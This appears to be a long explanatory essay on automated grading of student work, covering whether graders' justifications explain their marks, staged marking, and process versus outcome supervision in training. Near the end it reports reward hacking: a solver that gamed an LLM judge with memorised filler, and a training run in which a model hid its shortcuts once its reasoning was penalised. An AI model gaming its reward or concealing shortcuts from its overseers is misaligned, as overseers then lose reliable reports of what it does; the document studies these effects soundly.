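In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (2026), a student workshop paper, Talsania, Shah and Dhage looked for evidence in tutors' marking records. Ten expert tutors had marked 100 narrative essays between them, producing 400 records. Each record linked passages from the essay to criteria in the mark scheme, and the criteria to a score. The researchers wrote a formula that rebuilds a score from the record, then removed parts of the record and recalculated the score.

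Removing a whole criterion lowered the rebuilt score by an average of 34% for "description", 23% for "theme depth" and 20% for "characters", but typically by less than 1% for "opening", "ending" or "plot". The researchers say that removing cited passages had minimal impact, but they give no figure. They conclude that tutors cite passages mainly to justify a score, not to arrive at it.

Part of this result follows from the method. The formula rebuilds the score from the criteria and treats every passage cited under a criterion the same, so removing one of several passages cannot change the rebuilt score, however the tutor arrived at the mark. The researchers' extra check has a similar problem, because they identified the important criteria by removing them and measuring the effect, then confirmed the choice by removing them again. They did not alter an essay and have a tutor mark it again,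 and Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests concern the structure of explanations, not the causes of the marks.

They also found, without relying on the formula, that the number of passages a tutor cited under each criterion accounted for only 16% of the variation in scores. Tutors therefore did not simply add up their evidence, but the passages may still have influenced the scores, because a count ignores how good or bad each passage was.

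The objection that human justifications are often unfaithful too is probably right, though this study adds little evidence for it. But that is no reason to believe a model's justifications, and a model's are much easier to test. A tutor who receives the same script with one line changed may remember the first version, while a model in a fresh conversation has no record of it and can mark hundreds of altered scripts in an afternoon. Anyone who sells or adopts a grader has the means to run these tests.

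### What an unfaithful justification costs the student

Students use justifications to decide what to change. If the student with the black doghouse followed Llama 3's explanation, they would restate more clearly that black makes it warmer and still lose the point for the experiment. The mark of 1 was right, so checking marks alone would not have caught the problem with the explanation.

A plausible justification that doesn't explain the mark can mislead students in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a grader marks essays largely by length but tells students that their arguments need more evidence. One student adds two paragraphs of weak evidence, gets a higher mark because the essay is longer, and learns that weak evidence is good enough. Another replaces a weak example with a strong one of the same length, gets the same mark as before, and learns that better evidence is not worth the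 effort.

If the argument did need evidence, following the advice would still improve the essay, whether or not the missing evidence was the reason for the mark. A justification that describes the essay accurately but does not give the real reason for the mark can help a student write better and still be useless for predicting the next mark. It is also a poor basis for challenging the current mark, because refuting the stated reason does not address the real one.

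Developers could check whether the feedback explains the mark before students see it. They could revise a sample of scripts exactly as the feedback advises, keep the length the same, and have the grader mark them again. If the marks do not rise, the feedback has not identified what lowered the original marks.

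## Splitting the marking into separate, checkable decisions

Testing a justification after the fact takes work, because someone has to alter scripts and mark them again. A designer can instead build the grader so that the mark has to follow from decisions the grader has recorded. This requires different prompts and some ordinary software, but no retraining.

### Marking 16/64 in stages

The model first copies out the parts of the answer that bear on the mark scheme. It then decides whether the answer meets each criterion and quotes its evidence. Finally, a program checks the quotations and adds up the marks. For the student who struck out the sixes in 16/64 and wrote 1/4, a good result would look like this:

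| Criterion | Evidence quoted | Decision | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the common factor 16 | None found | Not met | 0 |
| Divides top and bottom by it | 16/64 with both sixes struck out | Not met | 0 |
| Answer 1/4 (independent) | 1/4 | Met | 1 |
| Total, added by the program | | | 1 |

The program can search the student's answer for each quotation and reject any decision whose quotation isn't there. This would have caught an error that Deng and colleagues found, in which a model credited a student with an explanation about equal concentrations when the whole answer was the word "solution". But the search works only if the model copies exactly. In the AutoSCORE example about stretching plastics, the student wrote "stating how much weight is put on each clamp", but the model's record has "indicate" instead of "stating", so a strict search would reject it. Handwritten answers have no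 text to search, so the model would have to point to a place on the page and a person would have to look.

A genuine quotation can still support a bad decision. Grader A, which gave this script full marks, could quote the struck-out sixes as evidence of division, and the program would accept the quotation and add up 3 marks. Grader C could quote the same sixes as a common factor and still reach the correct total through its two offsetting mistakes. But a teacher can now see each mistake in the row where it happened. Withheld marks are harder to check because there is often nothing to quote, so the teacher has to read the whole answer to make sure the model didn't miss something.

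Limiting what the model sees prevents some mistakes. Grader C withheld the answer mark because the method was invalid. If a separate call to the model decides that mark from the final answer alone, the method can't influence the decision. But the same restriction would cause mistakes under an "error carried forward" rule, where the marker needs the earlier lines.

### AutoSCORE

Wang and colleagues compared AutoSCORE, their two-stage grader, with a single call to the same model using the official mark scheme. They tested both on 6,656 responses from four sets in the public ASAP collection. Three sets contain short answers by 10th-grade students in science, biology and English, and the fourth contains 8th-grade essays of about 350 words. The table shows QWK for the single call, then for AutoSCORE.

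| Responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

AutoSCORE helped every model on the English answers and the essays, where the mark schemes have four or five components. In biology, where students mainly had to list key elements, splitting the task made both Llama models worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to benefit and that mistakes in the extraction carried over into the mark. GPT-4o's gain in science was tiny. On the essays, its QWK rose by 0.09, but the share of its marks that exactly matched the human mark fell from 28.0% to 26.9%. Even the best essay result is well below the average agreement of 0.75 that Uto reports between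 human raters on ASAP essays.

The comparison may also overstate what splitting achieves by itself. Wang and colleagues designed the record for each question by hand, deciding, for example, to count improvements to the experiment's design separately from improvements to its validity. The single-call grader did not get this help. Some of the gain may therefore come from a person working out what the mark scheme requires, which could also help a single call. In the Georgia study, supplying a human mark scheme raised accuracy without any extraction stage. The models tested were also old and were not reasoning models, which may go through the criteria before replying even in a single call.

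### Yes-or-no decisions

AutoSCORE's second call still determines the mark. Schaus and Ronval's system for handwritten exams uses the model only for yes-or-no decisions and adds up the points in code. They rewrote the examiners' criteria so that each could only add points, and tested the wording on up to five scripts per question before marking the rest.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average error on the four maths papers was between 4.7% and 7.1% of the marks available. On 85% to 92% of scripts, the model and the examiners agreed on whether the student had reached half marks. Schaus and Ronval looked at the largest disagreements and found that some were the examiners' mistakes. In one kind of mistake, an examiner clicked "100% correct answer" for a blank response because that button was next to the one for unanswered questions.

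A weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, used the same criteria and code but was too generous by nearly 5 marks out of 50 on the calculus paper. Its justifications suggested that, even with the marking split into separate decisions, it often credited a step because the formula looked right, without checking that the step was valid.

Schaus and Ronval did not run an end-to-end grader on these scripts, so their results don't show how much the separate criteria helped. They also compared the model with the examiners on totals, not on individual decisions.

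Some evidence suggests that models handle yes-or-no questions better than graded ones. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a test, not involving student work, in which Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy. On criteria with several levels, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average. Deng and colleagues likewise found strong agreement on two-way decisions about science answers, and weaker agreement as the mark scheme became finer.

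### What the sum guarantees

Adding the marks in code removes a source of error. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, had an older model, GPT-4, mark a whole physics problem at once. On one script it gave the five parts 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, which add up to 11, but reported a total of 11.5. The human total was also 11.5, so the addition error made the model's mark look exactly right.

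When software adds up the marks from each decision, those decisions determine the total, so anyone can redo the sum and work out how much overturning a decision would change it. But the model still makes each decision itself, and the justification it gives may not reflect how it reached that decision. It could also form an overall impression first and choose decisions to fit, which Schaus and Ronval say human examiners often do.

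Small error rates also compound across decisions. If a grader makes four independent decisions and each is right 95% of the time, all four are right on only 0.95⁴ = 81% of scripts. The total mark is right slightly more often, because a mark wrongly given can offset one wrongly withheld. With 28 criteria, the number on the Belgian geometry paper, all the decisions would be right on only 24% of scripts. Getting back to 81% would require each decision to be right 99.3% of the time.

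In AutoSCORE's extraction stage, for example, the model agreed with human annotators on whether there was a valid conclusion in 90% of a sample of 258 science answers. It got the number of design improvements right in 72% of the answers and the number of validity improvements right in 90%. If those errors were independent, all three would be right for only 58% of answers.

Errors often occur together. If bad handwriting spoils all four decisions at once, 5% of scripts have four wrong decisions and the other 95% have none. Errors that consistently lean in one direction distort the total more than random errors, which partly cancel. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 marked year 12 essays one criterion at a time and still gave about half a mark too much per criterion.

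Schaus and Ronval had the model mark the geometry paper four times to see how stable its decisions were. The model made the same decision all four times in 97% of cases, but only 49% of students got the same total every time, and 23 of the 435 passed in some runs and failed in others.

### The thermodynamics exam

Yeadon and colleagues cite a study of a 252-student thermodynamics exam as evidence that fine-grained mark schemes can make AI marking less accurate. This appears to be the 2024 study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, but its results are more complicated than that.

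GPT-4 marked the 15-point first problem of the ETH Zurich exam in three ways. The table shows how closely its marks followed the teaching assistants'. R² is 1 if a straight line relates the two sets of marks perfectly and 0 if it explains none of the variation.

| What GPT-4 had to return | Number of marks | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A mark for each criterion | 22 | 0.58 |
| A mark for each part | 5 | 0.56 |
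| One mark for the problem | 1 | 0.43 |

The most detailed mark scheme therefore gave the best agreement, but only by a small margin. When GPT-4 had to return 22 marks at once, it often left some out or awarded more points than a criterion carried, so the researchers had to keep repeating the request. They considered this too wasteful for the rest of the exam and used the coarser method instead. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that models go wrong with detailed mark schemes because they defer to the text they are given, but the errors in the 2024 study seem to come from difficulty keeping track of many marks. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the coarser methods used a worked solution in place of the list of criteria.

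A more serious problem with splitting is that GPT-4 may not have made the study's 22 marking decisions separately. Its marks for different criteria rose and fell together much more than the assistants' marks did. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that the model tended to judge the solution as a whole and had only a limited ability to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. On one script, its average total over ten runs was 11.5, the same as the assistants' total. But it gave an average of 0.92 out of 1 for an energy balance that the assistants had marked 0, and this error was offset by marks that were too low on other steps.

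Kortemeyer and colleagues recommended giving the model the criteria for one part at a time. A follow-up study published in 2025 did this, and *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares the results. R² for the whole exam was between 0.43 and 0.48 with three versions of the criteria, against 0.46 for the coarser method in 2024. Solving the bookkeeping problem had not brought the totals closer to the human graders' totals. But in both years the grader worked from a typed transcript of the handwriting and a description of the diagrams, and mistakes in these would have limited the accuracy of any method.

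In 2026, Kortemeyer gave GPT-6 Astra the original handwritten scripts and had it make 95 all-or-nothing decisions about each exam in a single reply. A program checked that every criterion appeared exactly once and added up the points. R² rose to 0.94, although the model's totals were on average nearly 2 points too high out of 69.5. Clearly, the results from the model that lost track of 22 criteria don't show what current models can do. But the model, the input and the criteria changed together, and Kortemeyer did not test GPT-6 Astra without separate criteria, so we can't attribute the improvement to splitting the marking. Kortemeyer also notes that the program doesn't check the physics, only the records and the arithmetic.

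### Splitting the answer or the mark scheme

A grader can go through the student's answer claim by claim, or go through the mark scheme and look for each point in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that the choice matters. Models had to decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or did not support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. On one set of 400 answers, half of them incomplete, the models were right this often:

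| Method | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | 57% | 78% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 72% | 85% |
| Split the reference into claims | 93% | 98% |

Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one worked at least as well as an overall judgement when the wrong answers were common misconceptions, where the judge had to spot a false claim. But a judge that works this way can confirm every claim without noticing what is missing. This suggests checking the answer against each point in the mark scheme instead, as AutoSCORE and the handwritten-exam system do. EduMARS is consistent with this, since its models came closer to the teachers' marks after writing a step-by-step mark scheme. However, a grader that follows the mark scheme may overlook a false statement that no criterion covers, so it could give full marks to an answer that makes every required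 point and then contradicts one of them.

Zhang's figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the incomplete answers were tidier than student answers usually are. They contained exactly half of the points in the reference, so checking the reference point by point was almost the same as applying the definition of a correct verdict.

### Reasons before the decision

Schaus and Ronval's format puts the justification before the yes-or-no decisions. The 2024 thermodynamics prompts called for the points before the explanation, and Zhang's prompts called for the verdict before the lists of claims. None of these studies varied the order alone, so they can't show whether the order matters.

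Zhang's results suggest that an instruction can help before the model has written any reasons. If the models kept to the requested order, telling them which text to split changed their verdicts before they had listed any claims.

The best evidence for writing reasons first is still Yeadon and colleagues' pilot with DeepSeek and Tapwal and colleagues' test of locked notes. This takes little extra work and probably helps, but neither experiment tested a current model on real student work.

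### Judgement that no mark scheme records

Separate decisions are only as good as the criteria they are based on. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* describes a pipeline for marking school economics in New South Wales that writes its own criteria for each question. It finds the relevant parts of the syllabus, looks up the official meaning of verbs such as "explain", drafts criteria and descriptions of each mark range, and then marks the answer.

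The researchers distinguish three levels of professional judgement. The first is set out in official documents, such as what "explain" requires. Markers learn the second from experience, including which misconceptions are common and how much evidence is enough. The third is setting standards, which examiners do together by comparing scripts across a whole year group. The pipeline uses the official documents and captures a little of what markers learn from experience, but it leaves people to set the standards.

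One four-mark question asked students to discuss the consequences of a sustained worsening of Australia's current account deficit. Under the official glossary, students asked to "discuss" an issue can give points for and/or against, but the developers had set the pipeline to require both. A student explained the harmful consequences well but mentioned nothing that might offset them. The pipeline gave 1 mark, while a human tutor gave 4 and called it a model response. The pipeline had applied its rule correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that the rule was wrong. Because the rule was written down, they could find it and change it, but until someone changes it, it will affect every question that uses "discuss".

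In another case, the answer was so badly misspelt that the tutor called it incomprehensible and gave 0. The pipeline found references to tax avoidance and environmental damage and gave 1 mark out of 4. The two marks reflect different standards for how hard a marker should work to understand a student, and the criteria did not set one.

The researchers also compared the pipeline with GPT-5 prompted directly, using 37 questions that the tutor had marked. The marks from the direct prompt agreed more closely with the tutor's. That prompt included the syllabus and five examples with the tutor's marks, which may have conveyed some of the tutor's habits that no official document records. This is weak evidence against splitting, because the comparison used few questions and only one tutor, who made some mistakes under time pressure.

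The pipeline did better on justifications. Two other language models compared its justifications with the tutor's, and their combined verdict favoured the pipeline on 26 questions and the tutor on none, with 11 ties. But they judged by the state's official marking principles, which the developers had built into the pipeline. They also assessed only how well each justification supported its mark, so the justification for giving 1 mark to the "discuss" answer could score well.

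## Rewarding the final answer or rewarding each step

The graders in the previous section used models as released. A developer can also retrain a model, using either outcome supervision, which rewards only the mark, or process supervision, which rewards the decisions behind it. Most research comparing the two is on models that solve maths problems, where a correct final answer is the equivalent of a correct mark.

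### The case for rewarding steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the general argument in 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and wanted people to be able to trust its answers because of how it reached them. We already trust much work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists estimate the age of stone tools from the layer of sediment around them, and they can defend each step even though nobody can look up the true age.

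Rewarding each step makes it possible to train models for tasks whose results nobody can observe for decades, if ever, such as judging the long-term effects of a policy. This works only if someone can break the task into short steps that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge each one now.

Marking is partly a task of this kind. A developer can immediately compare a grader's mark with a gold mark, but the gold mark is only another marker's judgement. The question is meant to measure whether the student understands fractions, and that is never observed as a result that anyone could train on. Someone who judges the steps can at least ask whether striking out digits is a valid way to divide.

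Ought's other argument is that anything a developer can measure is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model trained hard enough on the stand-in may find ways to score well that defeat the purpose. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant gets no extra reward for changing what they want. In marking, the stand-in is the gold mark. Because length predicts human essay marks well, a grader trained only to match them could get much of its reward by measuring length.

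Ought also explains how training on outcomes can undo a careful design. Suppose a developer trains both stages of a two-stage grader like AutoSCORE only to bring the total closer to the gold mark. The extraction stage could then learn to record whatever helps the scoring stage predict the total, such as "valid conclusion" for any long, fluent answer. The record would look the same to a teacher, even though that entry would no longer mean that the student's conclusion was valid.

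### Objections

Ought itself raises the most practical objection to rewarding each step, which is that a developer can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system for it. Researchers in computer vision and language processing replaced their early structured systems with ones trained end to end, which performed much better. Ought therefore expects strong pressure to train most systems on overall results. It hopes that a system built from parts with clear roles could resist this pressure by having one part reject any change that would blur those roles, but admits that this arrangement is more fragile than training on outcomes.

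Companies that sell graders face the same pressure. If schools compare products by QWK, a developer that accepts slightly lower agreement in return for sounder steps looks worse than its competitors. Step labels also cost more, because an exam board already has the marks for its past scripts, but someone would have to go back through the scripts to label each marking decision.

A deeper objection is that a written step is itself an outcome. When a grading model writes "criterion 2 not met", that line is the result of a lot of computation that nobody supervised. Ought's answer is to keep the steps small, which limits how much can happen unseen between them. Some supporters of process supervision accept a looser version, in which the model can reason privately for any length of time and a person judges the step it proposes before anyone acts on it. This still avoids rewarding a model for the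 results of a harmful action, but it reveals much less about how the model arrived at the step.

Judging steps also rewards whatever looks good to the judge. In a long engineering project, a judge who has not followed the work may be unable to tell a useful proposal from hundreds of plausible but useless ones. Learning enough to tell them apart could take nearly as long as doing the project. A step that is right for reasons the judge cannot follow will also score badly. Critics conclude that a system trained this way may perform far worse than one trained on results.

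These drawbacks should be smaller in marking. A script is short, the mark scheme sets out what counts, and a second examiner can check one decision without having followed a long project. Losing correct decisions whose reasons nobody can follow also matters less, because a student could not challenge them in an appeal. However, steps that only look good are just as much of a concern in marking, because a grader can learn to write the kind of reasoning its judge prefers.

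### What a reward model learns

Most of the experiments use a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's work. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds. Both output a probability that the work is "correct" after every step of a solution, but they learn from different labels.

An outcome-supervised reward model learns from the final answer. If the answer is right, every step in the solution is labeled "correct", and if it is wrong, every step is labeled "incorrect". A program can assign these labels without reading the steps. For a process-supervised reward model, people find the first serious mistake in each solution. The steps before it are labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect".

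Take two attempts at simplifying 16/64. One student strikes out the sixes. The other uses a sound method but slips in the last division.

| Attempt | Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes out the sixes | Remove the 6 from 16 and from 64 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Strikes out the sixes | The answer is 1/4 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Divides by 4 twice | Divide top and bottom by 4 to get 4/16 | Incorrect | Correct |
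| Divides by 4 twice | Divide by 4 again to get 1/5 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The answer 1/4 gets the process label "incorrect" because the label covers all the steps so far, not the latest one alone. The two reward models therefore learn to estimate different probabilities after step t:

Outcome-supervised score ≈ P(the final answer will be right, given the question and steps 1 to t)

Process-supervised score ≈ P(steps 1 to t are all correct, given the question and steps 1 to t)

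Training on this solution pushes an outcome-supervised model to score the struck-out sixes highly, but other examples can correct this. Striking out a shared digit in this way gives the right answer for only four two-digit fractions below 1: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If the training data includes solutions that use the method on many other fractions, most will have wrong answers, and the model will learn to give the method a low score. A model can therefore learn to recognise bad steps from outcomes alone, provided that those steps usually lead to wrong answers.

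Developers use the scores in two main ways. The first leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes many solutions to the same problem (96 in this experiment), and a program uses the reward model's scores to choose one. The program adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and returns the best-scoring solution that reached it.

The second way is to use the scores to train the solver. The solver writes many solutions, the reward model picks the best, and the solver learns to imitate what was picked. The cycle repeats several times. When Uesato and colleagues used a process-supervised reward model, they had it choose at every step. The solver proposed 96 next steps, the reward model chose one, and the solver continued from there.

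### The 2022 experiment

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used these methods on GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. They counted wrong final answers on 1,319 test problems. For most versions of the solver, they also had people check 200 solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps. They kept the two counts separate because anyone with an answer key can filter out a wrong answer, while a wrong step behind a right answer is much harder to catch. They cite education as one example of where this matters, since students need to see correct steps.

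One such solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are 2 days in a day, multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

In the table, solvers trained on "human solutions" learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, while the others saw only five worked examples in the prompt. In the first two rows, the solver returned its most common answer. In the rest, a reward model helped choose the answer.

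| What the solver learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
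| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Scores from an outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from an outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the main result. The two solvers gave wrong final answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers was much more likely to have a wrong step behind a right answer.

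Uesato and colleagues report that solvers trained directly on final answers never got below 12.4% for hidden errors, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. The 12.4% figure applies only to solvers that had seen hardly any human reasoning. The solver in the table's sixth row was also trained directly on final answers, but it had imitated human solutions first, and its figure is 3.7%.

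Outcome-supervised reward models also cut hidden errors. A solver that had not imitated human solutions had a hidden error rate of 5.5% when it learned from such a model's scores instead of from the final answers. The lowest rate in the table, 3.4%, comes from a solver that imitated human solutions and then learned from an outcome-supervised reward model trained without any step labels.

With 200 solutions, the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution, which is too small to mean much. The people checking the steps also often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both checkers saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough. The experiment is good evidence that some check on the steps reduces hidden errors, but it does not show which kind of reward model does this better.

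A model trained on final answers can also learn to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They also warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

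Faulty reasoning leads to a correct result much more easily in marking. A word problem can have almost any number as its answer, but a three-mark question has only four possible totals, and mistakes can cancel out, as grader C's did. If a reward model were trained on whether totals are right, many bad marking decisions would be labelled "correct", and the model would be less likely to learn what a good decision looks like. The experiment did not test this, since its models solved problems rather than marking students' work.

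### OpenAI's step labels

Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. Their process-supervised reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they ranked whole solutions by the product of these probabilities.

When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process-supervised model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Rewarding steps therefore also improved final answers, which it had barely done in the 2022 experiment. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels.

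The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which both kinds learned from the same solutions, with a large reward model supplying the labels instead of people. Process supervision still did better. However, they used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the solver, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when a model is trained to score well with a judge of its steps. Current models have long outgrown these problems, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

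### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding outcomes. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to methods such as reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. These methods usually reward only the final result. Ought feared roughly this reliance on outcomes, and a theoretical result helps explain why it has worked so well.

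In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie consider a learner that takes a series of steps, each of which earns some reward. With process supervision the learner sees the reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the sum. Researchers had widely assumed that learning from outcome supervision would take far more data, because the learner cannot tell which steps earned the reward.

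A mark scheme gives some intuition for why this need not be so. Suppose a student sees only the totals on a pile of marked scripts. If two scripts differ in a single criterion, the gap between their totals shows what that criterion is worth. With enough scripts of the right kinds, the student can work out most of the mark scheme without seeing marks for individual steps.

Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. The proof makes the standard assumption that the training data covers the kinds of situation and step that a good solver would encounter. The extra factor grows far more slowly than an exponential, but it could still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem would need a hundred times as much data.

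The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to earn a high total reward. It addresses whether the steps are sound only if the reward depends on that. If a solver is rewarded just for reaching 1/4, it can strike out the sixes in 16/64 and earn the full reward, and a learner that discovers this has succeeded by the theorem's standard. Similarly, a grader could learn efficiently to match gold totals and still mark like grader C.

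Jia and colleagues also proved that when a learner can check answers or try out continuations, it can build an ideal step reward from outcomes alone. The reward for a step is how much it raises the expected final result compared with what the solver would otherwise have done. Every step gets its own score, as in process supervision, but the score depends only on the step's effect on the expected result. For 16/64, it could reward striking out the sixes because that gives the correct answer, 1/4, though a human judging the steps would reject it.

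### When a model learns to please the judge

Human step labels are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model judge the reasoning. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *PAPO* that this can go badly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on maths problems. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each solution against a reference solution and a short mark scheme. It gave 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors or failure to address the problem.

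This judge scored whole solutions, so it was much closer to the end-to-end graders in earlier sections than to a step-by-step reward model of the 2022 kind. Its prompt even used the term "student solution" for the text being marked.

The solver improved at first, reaching 44.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, after about 300 training steps. Over the next 300 steps, its solutions grew much longer because longer solutions earned higher scores, while its accuracy stalled and then fell. Within another 100 steps, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% as the average reward reached its maximum of 1. By then the solver was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

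The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had a reference solution and an explicit rule about irrelevant answers, but it still gave irrelevant answers full marks. Students would be unlikely to stumble on such answers, so testing the judge on their work might never have revealed the weakness. The solver found it because training kept reinforcing whatever scored well. The result is a warning about graders in general, although GPT-OSS-20B is a small model and a stronger one might have been harder to fool.

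Rewarding only the final answer was stable, but it had a problem of its own. In this kind of training the solver writes a group of solutions to each problem, here eight, and learns from how each one's reward r compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A positive A makes the solver more likely to write solutions like that one. If all eight answers are right, every reward is 1 and every A is 0, so the solver learns nothing from that problem. As the solver improved, the share of solutions it learned nothing from rose from about 40% to 69%. Its accuracy peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0%.

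Tan and colleagues combined the two signals by calculating A separately for each and adding the results. They compared the judge's scores only among solutions whose final answer was right, so a wrong solution could not gain from a high judge score. Suppose all eight answers are right, and the judge scores four of them 1 and the other four 0.5. The outcome part is 0 for all eight, but the judge's part is +1 for the first four and −1 for the others, so training still favors the better reasoning.

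With this combined method, accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%, with no collapse. Multiplying the two rewards also prevented the collapse but reached only 46.7%, barely better than using final answers alone. On problems both solvers got right, the one trained with the combined method explicitly checked its answer in 39.7% of solutions, compared with 22.7% for the one trained on final answers.

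That is encouraging, but the benchmark results count only correct final answers. Tan and colleagues did not have people look for wrong steps behind the right answers, as Uesato and colleagues did, so they have not shown that hidden errors became rarer. The extra checking could reflect better reasoning or a judge that rewards visible checks. The method also depends on knowing which final answers are right. In marking, the gold mark would serve that purpose, but restricting the judge to marks that match it would not protect against a grader that matches for bad reasons.

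### Penalising what a model admits

A developer might also try to train bad reasoning out of a model by penalising it wherever it appears in writing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which something like this happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, also affected the model's written reasoning.

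According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone reading that reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

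The penalty hid shortcuts much more than it prevented them. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. The comparison does not show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, since models can learn more of them during training anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

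This differed from the process supervision that Lightman and colleagues used, where a judge checks whether each step is right, but both push a model to change the text that people later rely on to find out what it is doing. Suppose a grader writes in its notes that an essay is short and so probably weak, and the developer penalises every such remark. The grader may stop relying on length, or it may just stop mentioning it. The notes would look the same either way, and only a test that changes the essay's length could show which had happened.

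### Checking claims with a program

A judge that follows fixed rules is harder to impress with long or confident text. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first train a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that each claim appears in a predictable place. A program then extracts the claims and checks each one against a known truth. The reward combines these checks with the final result:

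R = R_format + R_answer + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ)

Each r is between 0 and 1 and measures how accurate one kind of claim is. The weights w add up to 1, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts relative to the answer. During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often, so the model cannot get most of the reward by repeating easy claims.

The main test was chess. The model had to compare several moves and then choose one. For each move it said, for example, whether it captured a piece, how likely it was to win and how the game might continue. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, supplied the reference evaluations. In the table, the error in win rate is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how often the model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest.

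| Model | Training | Found the best move | Error in win rate | Choice matched own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 0.31 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then moves | 53.4% | 0.45 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.22 | 97.8% |
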